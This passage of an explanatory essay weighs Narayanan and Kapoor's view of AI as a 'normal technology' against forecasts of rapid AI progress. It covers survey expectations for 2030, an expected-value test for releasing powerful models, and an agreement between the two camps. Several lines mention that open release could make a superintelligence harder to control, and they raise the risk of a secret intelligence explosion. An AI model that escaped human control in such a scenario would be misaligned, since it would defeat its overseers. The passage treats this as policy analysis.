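The three claims can fail separately. The description could be right about 2025 and the prediction wrong about 2030. Even if the prediction is right, the prescription could be bad, since a normal technology might need stricter rules than the team proposed. The prediction and the prescription also support each other, because AI is more likely to stay normal if organisations follow the advice and insist on human control.

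### Does the prescription survive if the prediction fails?

By late 2026 the evidence on the prediction was mixed. AI's abilities had grown much faster than nearly everyone expected, and AI was speeding up research at one of the companies that build it. But it had not had a large effect on economic growth or employment, which fits the essay's distinction between invention and adoption. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a survey that spring of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. About 80 per cent of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026. These are only expectations, and three of those groups had recently underestimated AI.

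The essay makes few dated claims, so it is harder to grade than *AI 2027*. One of its more testable predictions is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had roughly matched skilled human forecasters, so the prediction had not failed but looked doubtful.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly prepared for the possibility that their forecast was wrong. They separated measures that would help however AI turned out from those that would help only if it was a normal technology. The first group includes protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and giving early warning of new dangers. The second includes releasing powerful models for anyone to download and encouraging more companies to compete. They acknowledged that the measures in the second group could make a superintelligence harder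 to control.

The first group survives if the prediction fails, but the second may not. Suppose that releasing a powerful model brings 10 points of benefit if AI is normal and does 90 points of harm if it is not. If q is the chance that AI is not normal, releasing it is worthwhile when:

10(1 − q) > 90q

This holds only if q is below 10 per cent. Someone could share all of Narayanan and Kapoor's values and still reject this part of their advice because of a different forecast.

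In a joint article in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, the two teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor thereby accepted a limit to their prediction, though they doubted that AI would reach it soon. The two teams also agreed that companies should be more open, that governments need people who understand AI, that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

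Most of these recommendations overlap with the essay's first group of measures and with Plan A's demand for open research. The teams still disagreed about slowing AI down. If AI is normal, a slowdown postpones medicines and other benefits for little gain. Alexander granted that he is wrong about everything if AI produces only modest innovations in the 2040s, but added that "none of this really matters" in that case. His last claim is too generous to the plan, because patients could die waiting for drugs that a slowdown delayed.

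Both teams can still use evidence that arrives before they have to act. Governments could require openness now and agree in advance what would trigger a slowdown, such as outside inspectors finding that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research for six months. They would have to be more careful about releasing the most powerful models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a government can lift a slowdown if AI proves to be normal.
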